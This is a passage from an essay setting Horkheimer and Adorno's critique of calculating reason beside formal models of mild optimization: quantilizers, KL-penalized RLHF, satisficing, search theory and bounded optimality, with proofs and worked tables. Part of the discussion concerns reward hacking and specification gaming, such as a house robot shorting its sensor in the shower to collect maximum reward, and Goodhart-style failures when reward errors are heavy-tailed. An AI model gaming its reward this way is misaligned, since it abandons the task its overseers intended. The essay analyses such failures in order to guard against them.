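*Dialectic of Enlightenment* connects this kind of reason with trade. Horkheimer and Adorno write that bourgeois society is "ruled by equivalence", because it makes unlike things comparable by turning them into abstract quantities. A winter coat and a week's lodging have little in common, but if each costs $200, a buyer can treat them as the same. In their view, science does something similar to nature, where whatever cannot be put into numbers, and finally into one unified system, counts as an illusion. Horkheimer says in *The End of Reason* that philosophers could regard things as a uniform mass because the economy had already made them all equivalent to money.

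The book's most vivid example is sacrifice. When the Greeks offered a hind in place of a daughter, they were already letting one thing stand for another. But the chosen animal was sacred, and in that respect nothing could replace it, whereas any laboratory rabbit can be replaced by another. Horkheimer and Adorno are not nostalgic about this, and call magic "bloody untruth." They also see that people gained something from equivalence, because a person's parentage doesn't matter in a market. But she has to shape her abilities to fit goods that will sell. Enlightenment, they write, "amputates the incommensurable": it cuts away whatever has no common measure with other things.

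A utility function is a very pure case of equivalence, because it gives every outcome a number on one scale and so turns differences of kind into differences of amount. A quantilizer ranks its actions on the same scale before it picks one at random, so the objection applies to it as much as to a maximizer. Simon's two-valued pay-off goes even further, since it turns both $16,000 and $25,000 into a 1. Only his rule of separate minimums partly escapes this objection, because it judges pay and climate separately, though it still needs a number for each.

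Putting two things on one scale for one purpose doesn't make them alike, and need not make anyone think they are. A nurse in an emergency room ranks her patients by urgency and can still see each of them as a person. Horkheimer and Adorno need the stronger claim that people who calculate all day come to see only what they can calculate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to a similar gap in their argument. They equate formal thinking with the drive to make nature calculable, and treat what is calculable as what is useful, so they conclude that formal reason is a kind of instrumental reason. A number theorist who has no interest in applications is a counterexample to the second step. The danger they describe is real, but using numbers does not necessarily lead to it.

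Their worry also differs from that of a designer who fears Goodhart's law and so looks for a better measure or a weaker optimizer. Horkheimer and Adorno would object even to a perfect measure, because it would still treat everything people care about as amounts of one thing.

In *AI Sprints* (2025), David Berry of the University of Sussex applies this part of the critique to research with language models. He imagines a sociologist who asks a model to sort interviews about insecure work into themes. The model returns labels such as "financial stress" and "wellbeing." These look sensible, but they may come from the management and self-help literature in its training data, and they leave out questions about capitalism and power that a critical sociologist would ask. Berry fears that such tools will favor the knowledge that is easiest to quantify and formalize, and he cites Horkheimer and Adorno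 on the loss of qualitative difference.

His evidence is thin, since the interviews are hypothetical and his practical experience comes from building a program of about 1,000 lines with Google's Gemini. The example also concerns conventional categories more than numbers. Still, it shows why someone might think the fault lies in the form of a procedure. The labels would be no better if the model sorted half as many interviews or stopped at the first acceptable set of themes. Berry's remedy is for the researcher to choose the framework and judge the results herself. He writes about how scholars use these models and makes no claim about whether the models have goals or how hard they pursue them.

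### Odysseus at the mast

If the fault lies in the form of reason, it should show up in moderate people as well as greedy ones. Horkheimer and Adorno find it in Odysseus. In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, he has to sail past the Sirens, whose song is so beautiful that nobody who hears it escapes. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, tells them to row, and has himself tied to the mast so that he can listen but can't go to the Sirens. The more the song attracts him, the tighter he has the ropes pulled.

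Horkheimer and Adorno admire the trick. The Sirens have a kind of ancient legal claim on every passing sailor, and Odysseus finds a loophole, because the contract never required the listener to be free to move. But they think everyone on board loses something by his escape. The rowers know only that the song is dangerous, not that it is beautiful. Odysseus hears it as a concertgoer would, as something that cannot affect what he does next. He survives by suppressing desires that were much of what made survival worth having. People who renounce in this way, they write, give away more of their life than they get back.

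Horkheimer and Adorno regard this self-restraint as instrumental reason at work. Odysseus learns to be patient and to do without. When he has to pass Scylla, a monster that snatches men from ships, he includes the loss of some companions in his calculation. Horkheimer and Adorno describe the whole enlightened outlook as moderate in its pleasures, devoted to the "middle way" and distrustful of any guide except the lesser evil. The same book discusses the novels of the Marquis de Sade, whose characters pursue pleasure to every extreme. They follow such strict rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that the organization comes to matter more than the pleasure. Horkheimer and Adorno find the same calculating reason in Sade's libertines and the patient Odysseus, although the libertines want far more. If Horkheimer and Adorno are right, optimizing less does not by itself make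 an agent reason differently.

Jon Elster reads the scene at the mast in almost the opposite way. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he treats it as a model of how a sensible person copes with weakness of will. If she foresees that she will give in to temptation, it is rational for her to put it out of reach beforehand. *Rational Self-Commitment* discusses a modern Ulysses who goes home because he knows that if he walks past a certain bar, he will not be able to refuse his friends' invitation. A perfectly rational man could walk past and decline. Elster therefore calls self-binding an imperfect or second-best rationality, which takes account of passion as well as reason.

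Elster says that the ropes are a good means to Odysseus's end, and Horkheimer and Adorno agree, since they call his cunning "defiance made rational." They disagree about whether that is all that needs saying. Elster's remedy assumes that the crew should obey the Odysseus who gives the order, not the one who begs for release. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

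They can't trust the earlier one just because he came first. Suppose a student asks her flatmates to lock her in her room until she finishes an essay, and an hour later she shouts that she smells smoke. They should obey the later request, because she has a better reason for it. To see this, they have to consider what she wants each time and why, as well as when she said it. Elster leaves some room for such judgments. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, explains that alongside the economists' "thin" theory of rationality, Elster has a "broad" one that also examines whether beliefs and preferences are rational. So it would be unfair to say he thinks reason has nothing to do with ends.

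The story also can't support everything Horkheimer and Adorno conclude from it. Odysseus restrains himself because the Sirens will kill him if he doesn't, and any creature that wanted to live would need some such restraint, whatever form its reasoning took. Horkheimer and Adorno admit that in society as it is, someone who refused to renounce anything would lose everything. They are therefore objecting to a world in which people have to either mutilate themselves or perish, and they hope for one that no longer needs renunciation. This makes it harder to blame the form of reason alone.

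### Striving without limit

Adorno also criticized the ideal of constant striving in *Minima Moralia*, a book of short reflections published in 1951. He dislikes the usual answers to what a free society would be for, which are the fulfillment of human possibilities or the richness of life. He thinks the ideal of the endlessly active and creative person, with its "chubby-cheeked insatiability", is modeled on a factory that produces for the sake of producing. The only goal he states outright is a crude one, that nobody should go hungry any more. A society that had reached it might grow bored with development and leave some possibilities unused, "instead of storming alien stars under a confused compulsion." The piece, titled "Sur l'eau" ("on the water"), ends with someone floating on their back, doing nothing and looking at the sky.

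Herbert Marcuse, another member of the institute, made a similar complaint in *Eros and Civilization* (1955). Freud had argued that civilization requires people to repress their drives because the world does not supply what they need without work. Marcuse replied that much of the repression in modern societies goes beyond what any civilization would need and serves to keep some people in power over others. He called the rule behind this extra repression the performance principle, under which society ranks people by how well they compete economically. He thought the demand to perform became harder to justify as machines took over more of the necessary work.

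So the school objects to more than form. Adorno and Marcuse would think better of a society, and perhaps of a machine, if it did not try to get as much as possible of anything. But they don't regard limitless striving as a separate problem. In *The End of Reason*, Horkheimer describes how people who had once worked for salvation came to work for work's sake and to seek profit for profit's sake. Once a means has become the end, there is no clear point at which to stop. A woman who wants money for a house has enough when she can buy the house, but if she just wants money, no sum is enough. On this account, a person who cannot say what her striving is for is likely to strive without limit, and a cap on her striving would not enable her to say what it is for.

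Adorno's floating figure also differs from a satisficer in how it responds to plenty. A satisficer adjusts its aspiration level to what it finds, so when surrounded by plenty it will come to demand more. Adorno hopes that people who no longer lived in need would demand less, and would do so "out of freedom" rather than because searching had come to take too much effort.

Adorno approves of only some kinds of stopping. In the *Odyssey*, some of the crew eat the lotus, forget about going home and want only to stay where they are. Horkheimer and Adorno call their contentment an illusion of happiness, as impoverished as the life of animals, and say that Odysseus was right not to stay. Yet in "Sur l'eau" Adorno recommends doing nothing, "like an animal." The passages are compatible if what matters is how people come to stop. The lotus-eaters have only forgotten their troubles, while Adorno's floater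 lives in a society that has ended hunger and decided that it has enough. The distinction is attractive, but Adorno doesn't explain how people would reason their way to such a decision, and without that explanation it is hard to tell his free society from one that has merely lost interest.

### Did the Enlightenment destroy itself?

Defenders of the Enlightenment reply that Horkheimer blames the wrong people. The Nazis went against Voltaire's program when they burned books, scorned universal rights and crushed free discussion. If reason decayed in Germany, it decayed because Germans abandoned Enlightenment values, not because they followed them. Britain and the United States had equally advanced science and industry, and neither became a dictatorship.

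Horkheimer and Adorno say in their preface that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking. They also agree that the values were abandoned. In his 1946 lecture, Horkheimer asks how old and intelligent nations could discard their humanistic culture overnight and still apply science to every last detail of the murder factories. He explains that the culture had already lost its hold. Scientific thinking had no place for the soul, natural law or the absolute worth of the individual, and people went on respecting these ideas mostly out of habit.

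He rejects a return to the old beliefs as a remedy. "There is no intellectual way back," he says, because people who no longer find a doctrine credible will accept it only under a sort of mass hypnosis, and then cling to it fanatically. He wants the Enlightenment to go forward and examine what its own criticism has done. Jürgen Habermas, who later revised the critique, thought it was so sweeping that it left no rational standpoint from which to make it.

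The reply seems to me better history than Horkheimer's answer. He shows at most that scientific criticism left moral beliefs without support. He doesn't show that this is why Germany fell to the Nazis when other industrial countries did not. Defeat in war and mass unemployment are more obvious possible explanations for the difference.

The reply does less damage to Horkheimer's account of reason. Its defenders hold that people were wrong to give up tolerance and equal rights. They may mean only that this turned out badly for those who did it, but then they have no objection to those who profited. If they mean that tolerance is a better end than persecution, whoever profits, they are claiming that reason can judge between ends. To defend that claim, they need more than the subjective reason Horkheimer attacked.

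## The view that mild optimizers are maximizers under a limit

Horkheimer and Adorno thought that moderation does not by itself change the form of a person's reasoning. Economists and computer scientists have reached a similar conclusion about mild optimizers. They show that a mild optimizer solves a maximization problem with one extra element, such as a cap, a penalty or a cost. If this works in general, mildness is a feature of the problem an agent faces, not of how it reasons.

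### Taylor's quantilizer

To state Taylor's quantilizer exactly, let D(a) be the probability that the base distribution gives to action a, U(a) the expected utility of a, and q the top fraction that the quantilizer samples from. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines it formally. As a procedure, it has four steps:

1. Rank the actions by U(a).
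2. Go down the ranking, adding up the base probabilities, until the total reaches q.
3. Give every action above this cut-off the probability D(a)/q. Give the action at the cut-off whatever probability remains, and all lower actions zero.
4. Pick an action at random with these probabilities.

Suppose the walker's three rainy-day options are equally likely and q is one-half. The raincoat ranks first, so its probability of being chosen is ⅓ ÷ ½ = ⅔. The umbrella is at the cut-off and has the remaining ⅓. The expected utility is 5.4, compared with 5.6 for a maximizer and about 4.9 for someone who picks among all three at random.

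With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution D. As q shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer that picks only the best action among those to which D gives nonzero probability.

The safety guarantee follows from step 3, which ensures that no action gets more than 1/q times its base probability. Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more and which the utility function may leave out entirely. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer picks a, then

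Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [D(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm of imitation, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Among all policies that respect the same cap, the quantilizer also has the highest expected utility. To prove it, let P be any other such policy, let t be the expected utility of the action at the cut-off, and consider the sum

Σ [Q(a) − P(a)] × [U(a) − t].

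Above the cut-off, Q(a) is as high as the cap allows, so neither bracket is negative. Below it, Q(a) is zero, so neither bracket is positive. At the cut-off itself, the second bracket is zero. So no term of the sum is negative. Since the probabilities in Q and in P each add to 1, t cancels and the sum equals the quantilizer's expected utility minus that of P, which means P cannot do better than the quantilizer.

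A looser cap would break the guarantee. If a policy gave some action more than 1/q times its base probability, and all the harm came from that action, the policy would exceed the bound.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with scores from 1 to 1,000. The top-scoring action causes 10,000 units of harm, which the score doesn't include, and the other actions cause none.

| Policy | Expected score | Expected harm |
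|---|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 500.5 | 10 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 750.5 | 20 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 100 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 1,000 |
| Maximizing | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Going from q = 0.1 to maximizing adds 49.5 to the expected score and 9,900 to the expected harm. The example is a worst case, because the harmful action is the highest-scoring one, which a quantilizer can choose at any q. If the lowest-scoring action had been harmful instead, even a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would never have chosen it.

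### Finding the cap by maximizing

So far the cap looks like a restraint that someone has put on a maximizer from outside. But an agent can also arrive at it by maximizing. Suppose the agent knows that the hidden harm averages at most k under the base distribution, and nothing more about it. It wants the highest value it can guarantee, counting value as score minus harm. In the worst case, all the harm lies in the action whose probability the policy has raised by the largest factor, so a policy P guarantees

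E_P[U] − k × (the largest value of P(a)/D(a)),

where E_P[U] is the expected score under P. Whatever that largest factor is, the best policy with that factor is a quantilizer, by the proof above. The agent then only has to find the best q. In the example k is 10, and the guarantee is highest at a q of about 0.14, where it comes to 859. Imitation guarantees 490.5 and outright maximizing guarantees −9,000.

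In the best argument for the view that mild optimizers are maximizers, the agent scores every policy by what that policy can guarantee and picks the one with the highest score. It acts mildly because it knows its scores may be too high.

How mild the agent should be under this calculation depends on what it might be wrong about. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden effects can be very bad but only moderately good. If they can also be extremely good, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, people might sometimes take an action that saves a million lives and equally often take one that kills a million people. The average harm is then zero, but a quantilizer may keep the second action and drop the first. Only imitation is safe in such cases. If the possible losses are limited and the gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing,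 not from anything in between.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reach a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. A robot that maximizes reward will stay in the shower. One that picks at random among the high-reward situations will mostly do something useful, provided the situations where the high reward is accurate greatly outnumber those where it is an error. Everitt and colleagues also prove that if the errors can take any form, no robot can do well in the worst case.

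Carey's experiments on three simulated games had mixed results. Quantilizers beat the programs trained to maximize in all three. They clearly beat imitation only in the game with a hopping robot, and did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were approximations that learned from a few hundred or a few thousand games played by people, so the results are weak evidence about the design itself.

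A still simpler policy draws ten actions at random from the base distribution and takes the best one. The chance of drawing a particular action is at most ten times its base probability, so the expected harm is at most ten times that of imitation, the same bound as for a quantilizer at q = 0.1. In the example, this policy has an expected score of about 910 and an expected harm of just under 100. It is plainly maximizing, and it is mild only because it chooses among ten actions.

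### A penalty for departing from the base distribution

Developers of language models use a different limit, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a base model, fit a reward function to people's judgments of its answers, and then train the model to earn a high reward. They also penalize it for departing too far from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

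KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) log[P(a)/D(a)],

which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as P favors actions that are rare under D. The ideal result of the training is the policy that maximizes

E_P[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖D),

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. The solution multiplies each base probability by exp(βU):

P*(a) = D(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z.

Z is the sum of all the weighted probabilities, and dividing by it makes them add up to 1.

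Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs no calculus. From the formula for P*,

log[P(a)/P*(a)] = log[P(a)/D(a)] − βU(a) + log Z.

Averaging both sides over P, dividing by β and rearranging gives

E_P[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖D) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(P‖P*).

The left side is the training objective, and only the last term on the right depends on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so P* is the only policy that maximizes the objective. As β goes to 0, P* approaches the base distribution, and as β grows without limit, the probability of the top-scoring action approaches 1.

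The next table applies several limits to the same 1,000 actions.

| Policy | Expected score | Expected harm | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 100 | 2.30 |
| Best of ten random draws | 909.6 | 99.6 | 1.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 900.5 | 99.5 | 1.30 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.027 | 963.5 | 266 | 2.30 |

The first three policies do almost the same expected harm, and the quantilizer has the highest score of the three, as the proof about the cap requires. The quantilizer and the penalized policy in the last row are optimal for different problems. At the same KL divergence, the penalized policy scores higher than the quantilizer but does more than twice the harm.

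A KL penalty has no sharp cut-off, but it makes some actions more likely than they were under the base distribution and the rest less likely. With β = 0.01, the top 230 actions become more likely and the other 770 less likely. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) has the same figure for language models when an answer's reward is its rank among the base model's answers. With a penalty of equivalent strength, only the top 23 percent of answers become more likely, and with one ten times weaker, only the top 5 percent do.

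The penalty protects less against rare disasters than the cap does. KL divergence is an average over actions, so it can stay small while one rare action becomes much more likely. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand, and scaling down the rest, adds only about 0.006 to the divergence. A quantilizer can't raise any probability a thousandfold unless q is 0.001 or less.

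Kwa and colleagues prove that the KL penalty can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence but are no more useful than the base model. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, weakening the penalty makes the best policy more and more useful. They found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open-source reward models, but they warn that later reward functions may have them.

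### Satisficing as maximizing

An agent that maximizes the expected value of Simon's two-valued pay-off picks the option most likely to have a satisfactory outcome. If no option is certain to have one, the agent is far from mild.

Suppose a machine's utility is 1 if a warehouse holds at least 100 paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. After making 100 by its own count, the machine is 99 percent sure that it has enough. Recounting and replacing any that are missing could raise this to 99.9 percent, and a second recount to 99.99 percent. The gains shrink but never reach zero. The machine also has a reason to post guards and build a second warehouse, in case of theft or fire. It has no other use for the resources this takes, because its utility depends only on the 100 paperclips. It would stop only if no further step could raise the probability.

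Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, see a related difficulty with utility functions that flatten out. An agent with a single objective still gains a little from more reward, so it keeps going. They suggest that utility might fall once the agent has enough, for example

u = −|ω − R|,

where R is the total reward and ω is the target. This gives the machine a reason not to make a surplus of paperclips. But a maximizer of this function still gains whenever it becomes surer of hitting the target exactly, so it would go on recounting.

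A real satisficer could avoid all this by applying its standard to the probability of success. It would accept any plan with at least a 99 percent chance of success and not care about the remaining 1 percent. MIRI notes that a plan to maximize would often pass this standard too, but the satisficer has no reason to prefer it. This satisficer is therefore not a maximizer with a two-valued utility, which would keep trying to raise the probability of success after the satisficer had stopped.

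The satisficer is better described as a maximizer under the quantilizer's cap. Suppose it draws options at random from the base distribution and takes the first that scores at least 901. It then chooses each of the top 100 actions equally often, exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.1. By the earlier proof, no policy with the same cap has a higher expected score, so the satisficer solves a maximization problem even though it never compares two options.

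The two designs behave differently when the options change. If the best 100 actions disappear, the quantilizer picks one of the best 90 remaining actions, while the satisficer finds no acceptable action until it lowers its standard.

Kwa and colleagues apply the same model to a satisficer that picks acceptable actions at random, and find that it has the same weakness as the KL penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the true value of an acceptable action falls back to that of an average action as the standard rises. If the errors are light-tailed, the true value can rise without limit. Both results assume that the errors are independent of the true value. They support the view that satisficing and maximizing differ in degree, because how heavy-tailed the errors are matters more than whether the agent satisfices or maximizes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise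 cautions that weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward.

### The cost of looking further

Simon's house seller did best by setting an acceptance price for each day. In 1961 the economist George Stigler based a theory of search on this sort of calculation. In his account, a shopper compares what she expects to save by asking one more seller with what it costs her to ask.

Suppose each shop's price for a certain bicycle is equally likely to be anywhere between $400 and $500, and each visit costs $2 in time and bus fare. Stigler's shopper decides in advance how many shops to visit. The lowest of n prices averages 400 + 100/(n + 1) dollars. A sixth visit lowers this average by $2.38 and a seventh by only $1.79, so she should visit six shops. She can expect to spend about $426, including the visits.

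Later economists let her decide after each visit. Her best rule is then to buy at the first price at or below r, where r is the price at which one more visit would save her exactly what it costs on average:

E[max(r − x, 0)] = 2,

with x the next price. Here the left side is (r − 400)²/200, so r is $420. She will need five visits on average, and she can expect to spend $420 in all, including the visits.

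She would look like a satisficer to someone watching her, because she has a fixed standard, checks each price against it and buys the first bicycle that passes, without ranking the shops. She differs from a satisficer in how she arrived at the $420. If the cost of a visit fell to 50 cents, she would lower her standard to $410, whereas a satisficer who had picked $420 because it sounded about right would have no reason to change it.

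Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, connect the KL penalty with the difficulty of search. An agent that draws options at random needs ten draws on average to find one in the top tenth. They assume that the difficulty of a two-stage search is the sum of the difficulties of its stages, so difficulty must grow with the logarithm of the expected number of draws. The natural logarithm of ten is 2.30, which is also the KL divergence of the quantilizer with q = 0.1. On this reading, the penalty in E_P[U] − (1/β) KL(P‖D) represents the effort of deliberation, and β sets how much the agent can deliberate. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, had already shown that an agent maximizes expected utility when deliberation takes no effort. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian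 Revolution* (2020) presents this kind of trade-off as one model of Simon's bounded rationality.

An agent can even reach the penalized optimum by a kind of satisficing. In the algorithm of Ortega and colleagues, it draws options at random from the base distribution and accepts each with probability exp(β(U − U*)), where U is the option's utility and U* is the highest possible utility. Its choices then follow P* exactly. Whether an option is the best depends on every other option, but this agent can choose after inspecting only a small part of the set. The average number it has to inspect does not grow with the size of the set as long as the proportions of good and bad options stay the same.

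Search theory leads to an infinite regress when it includes the cost of deliberation. An agent that maximizes utility minus this cost, U − C, faces a new maximization problem, which also takes deliberation to solve. Including the cost of that deliberation creates a third problem, and so on. Ortega and colleagues add that each problem is typically harder than the one before. They conclude that no agent can fully account for its own costs of reasoning.

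In their solution, the agent doesn't calculate these costs. It tries to maximize U until something interrupts it, then goes with the best answer it has found. To an outside observer, it looks as if it had maximized U − C. This avoids the regress, but the trade-off between thought and its cost is only in the observer's description, because the agent itself did not weigh them.

### Choosing the program instead of the act

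Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian offered another way out of the regress in 1995, with the idea of bounded optimality. They asked which program a given machine should run, instead of which act it should choose. If V(p, M, E) is the expected utility that machine M obtains in environment E when it runs program p, the bounded optimal program is

p* = arg max V(p, M, E),

where p ranges over all the programs that M can run. The machine doesn't have to deliberate about how long to deliberate. It runs p*, which may include some such deliberation if that is worth its time.

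A mail-sorting machine might receive one letter per second. One program reads 99 percent of addresses correctly but takes two seconds for each, so it handles only half the letters and sorts 49.5 out of every 100 correctly. Another takes one second and reads 90 percent correctly. The second program is much better, even if it works by accepting the first plausible reading of each address. A person who is maximizing can therefore choose a bounded optimal program that satisfices.

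This fits Simon's distinction between finding the best act and finding a good procedure for choosing acts. It also leaves the hard part of the problem to whoever picks the program. Comparing two programs for sorting mail is easy, but finding the best program a machine could run is usually far beyond anyone's ability. Designers try several and keep one that works well enough, so a program chosen this way is itself the product of satisficing.

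### Can anything fail to maximize?

Critics object that this approach makes everything a maximizer, so calling satisficers maximizers does not distinguish them from anything else. Any agent maximizes utility if we assign a utility of 1 to whatever it does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A stone lying in a field also maximizes utility if lying there has a utility of 1. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one can always construct a function that a given policy optimizes.

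The objection is right about descriptions made up afterward to fit the behavior. A description has content if we can state the utility function before we see the choice, and if the function stays the same when the options change. The description of the bicycle shopper meets both conditions as long as we measure the cost of a visit independently. If that cost fell and she didn't visit more shops, the theory would be wrong about her. But if an economist inferred the cost from when she stopped searching, the theory would fit any stopping point.

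Quantilizers and KL-penalized policies fit this view well, because their designers began by writing down the optimization problem, and the same formula applies to any set of actions. But these policies don't maximize expected utility in the ordinary sense. Suppose two actions have the same expected utility and each has a base probability of one-half. An expected utility maximizer is indifferent between taking the first action and tossing a coin to choose between them. The KL-penalized agent strictly prefers the coin, because always taking the first action would depart from the base distribution. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions on preferences rule out this strict preference. Ortega and colleagues point out that under expected utility theory, there is always a best policy that involves no randomness.

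*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, an online proposal for safer AI, treats this difference as important. It recommends that a powerful AI system never maximize a function of the state of the world, but might be allowed to maximize a function of its own policy, such as how random the policy is. A penalized policy falls between the two, because its formula contains both the utility of outcomes and the distance from the base distribution. A discussion in Forethought's newsletter similarly contrasts quantilizers with AI systems that avoid risk because extra gains are worth less and less to them. These risk-averse systems still maximize expected utility.

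So these designs are maximizers of a different quantity. Whether that makes them a different kind of reasoner depends on which feature one cares about. They still need to put their actions on a single scale, and they depart from ordinary maximizing to protect against errors in that scale. In both respects they are closer to the maximizer than to Simon's job seeker.

The mathematics also doesn't show how an agent reasons. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the same distribution P* without treating it as a compromise between reward and caution. It takes the base distribution as a prior belief and exp(βU) as the strength of the evidence for each output, so P* is the belief updated on that evidence. As with Elster's act of revenge, the result alone doesn't show which process produced it.

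The case is weakest for the job seeker. We can give a utility of 1 to every job that meets all three of her minimums and 0 to the rest. That describes her well until no job meets all three and she settles for a colder town. Then we have to replace the function, and the original gave us no way to predict whether she would give up the climate or the salary.

An observer has even more freedom if they can also change the decision rule. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) lists the classical rules that Simon started from, including one that picks the option with the best worst outcome. With a two-valued pay-off, this rule accounts for a seller who refuses a buyer with a 90 percent chance of paying, if we also count looking for another buyer as a safe option. Expected utility with the same pay-off did not account for the refusal. But an observer who can choose both the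 function and the rule after the fact can fit almost anyone's choices, so the fit doesn't show that the job seeker ever had a rate at which she would trade dollars for sunshine.

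## The view that aiming for enough is a real departure from maximizing

Simon's satisficers settle for enough because they lack information or computing power. Given two acceptable offers, they take the better one. But the philosopher Michael Slote (1985), in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, thinks a reasonable person may turn down something better, even when it has no added drawback, because she already has enough.

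### Turning down a snack

Slote imagines an office worker in the middle of the afternoon. She has had a good lunch and is neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator next to her desk holds free snacks, and she knows she would enjoy one, but she doesn't take one because she is fine as she is. She isn't dieting, saving her appetite for dinner or too busy to eat.

The Epicureans also recommended modest desires, but only because they thought such desires made life more pleasant overall. Slote's moderation serves no further goal. It also differs from asceticism, since an ascetic tries to have as little enjoyment as possible, while the office worker wants more enjoyment, but only up to a point.

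A snack is so trivial that she may not think she is giving up anything good. Slote therefore adds a fairy-tale hero who is granted one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. The hero knows he would be better off with more. Fairy tales are full of lessons about human folly, but Slote points out that they don't usually treat this wish as foolish.

In another example, a woman selling her house gets a firm offer that she considers good enough. The buyer thinks she is out of town and doesn't expect an answer for several days. Her agent tells her to wait in case a better offer comes in. She would lose nothing by waiting and would raise her expected utility, but she accepts at once.

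If firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 arrive together, Slote sees nothing to stop her from taking the $90,000, because she may need the extra money one day and doesn't have to strive for it. This concession brings her closer to Simon's seller. The snack and the wish are the cases in which someone plainly rejects the better option.

A maximizer might reply that the office worker doesn't want the snack, so she loses nothing by leaving it. Slote answers that what a person most wants can differ from what is best for her. A man who gives his life for others may be doing what he most wants, but he is not pursuing his own greatest good.

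This works if utility measures a person's well-being. If utility only represents her preferences, the office worker gets exactly what she prefers by going without the snack. Byron, in the *Introduction* to a 2004 collection on satisficing, describes someone who has a bottle of Zinfandel and a bottle of Shiraz and, at that moment, prefers the Zinfandel. If her preference already takes account of every reason she has, it is hard to see why she might rationally open the Shiraz. In *Why Ethical Satisficing Makes Sense and Rational Satisficing Doesn't*, Dreier (2009) similarly worries that satisficers cannot explain what makes an option better without already assuming what people should aim at. Slote therefore needs an idea of a person's good that is independent of her aims. This idea is not far-fetched, since people sometimes knowingly act against their own good.

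### A reason to take less

The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that the hero has a reason to choose moderate wealth but no reason to choose it over great wealth, since both would be enough.

Slote replies that great wealth is much *more* than the hero needs, which is not true of moderate wealth. To show that this can be a reason, he asks why most people who are offered a choice of one or two free copies of the morning paper take one. A second copy would not make them worse off, but they have no use for it.

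A critic can accept this and say that lack of need only breaks ties. Slote finds that position unstable. He compares it to the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick's use of equality only to decide between outcomes with equal total happiness, and argues that a consideration that counts at all should count for more than that. But a reason can be real and still too weak to outweigh any gain. The second newspaper is useless to its reader, whereas more money would make the hero better off, by Slote's own description.

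Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* sets a stricter standard. A satisficer in his sense knows all her options and how they rank, but picks a lesser one because she aims at enough of some good purely for its own sake. Someone who wants as much as possible but holds back to respect another person's rights does not qualify. On Tucker's reading of Slote's 1989 book, the moderate person doesn't qualify either, because she has a standing reason to take the better option and weighs her lack of need against that reason.

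Tucker shows how strict satisficing could nevertheless make sense. Some reasons may justify a choice without requiring it. Until a person is well off, she ought to take any improvement unless something else counts against it. After that, she may take or leave further improvements. If she can have 9 million units of well-being or 9 million and one, the goodness of 9 million is enough to justify either choice. Critics assume there are no such reasons, which Tucker says is what they have to prove. He finds no good argument on the other side either, and calls the result a kind of stalemate.

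### Settling for less as a means

Byron (1998), in *Satisficing and optimality*, argues that people who think reason only serves given ends cannot consistently allow satisficing. Koomen (2024), in *Deliberating in the world*, describes the argument. People pursue narrow goals for the sake of broader ones, as when someone diets to stay healthy. Settling for a diet that is merely good enough is rational only if it serves her health. Her health serves a broader goal in turn, and the chain ends with the goal of making her life go well. No further goal can justify settling for less at that level, so she has to optimize there. Any reasonable satisficing on narrower goals is part of that effort.

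Koomen objects that nobody could make the necessary comparison. To know whether a diet makes her life go as well as possible, a woman would have to weigh her health against her pleasure in food, her mood and her friendships. This is a good objection to telling people to calculate this way, but a weaker one to Byron's claim about what makes satisficing rational, since a habit can be good for someone's life even if she never works out how good.

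A better reply is to question whether settling for less always needs a further goal to justify it. A person can want her life to go well without wanting it to go as well as possible. Byron's chain of goals shows that some goal comes last, but it doesn't show that she has to maximize that goal, and Slote and Tucker deny that she does.

Byron's introduction to the 2004 collection suggests another defense of Slote. Morality may require someone to call an ambulance for a stranger but not to risk her life for him. Reason might likewise require only an option that is good enough, and a person who chooses the best would be doing more than reason requires. This defense would need a theory of what reason demands apart from efficiency, so Simon could not use it, because his bounded rationality, as Daston says, is about efficient means to a given end.

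In *Rationality within Reason* (1992), David Schmidtz takes a middle position. He distinguishes a *local* optimum, in which one part of a person's life goes as well as possible, from a *global* optimum, in which her whole life does. A person who tried to find the best possible toothpaste would waste time she needs for other things, so a global optimizer often satisfices.

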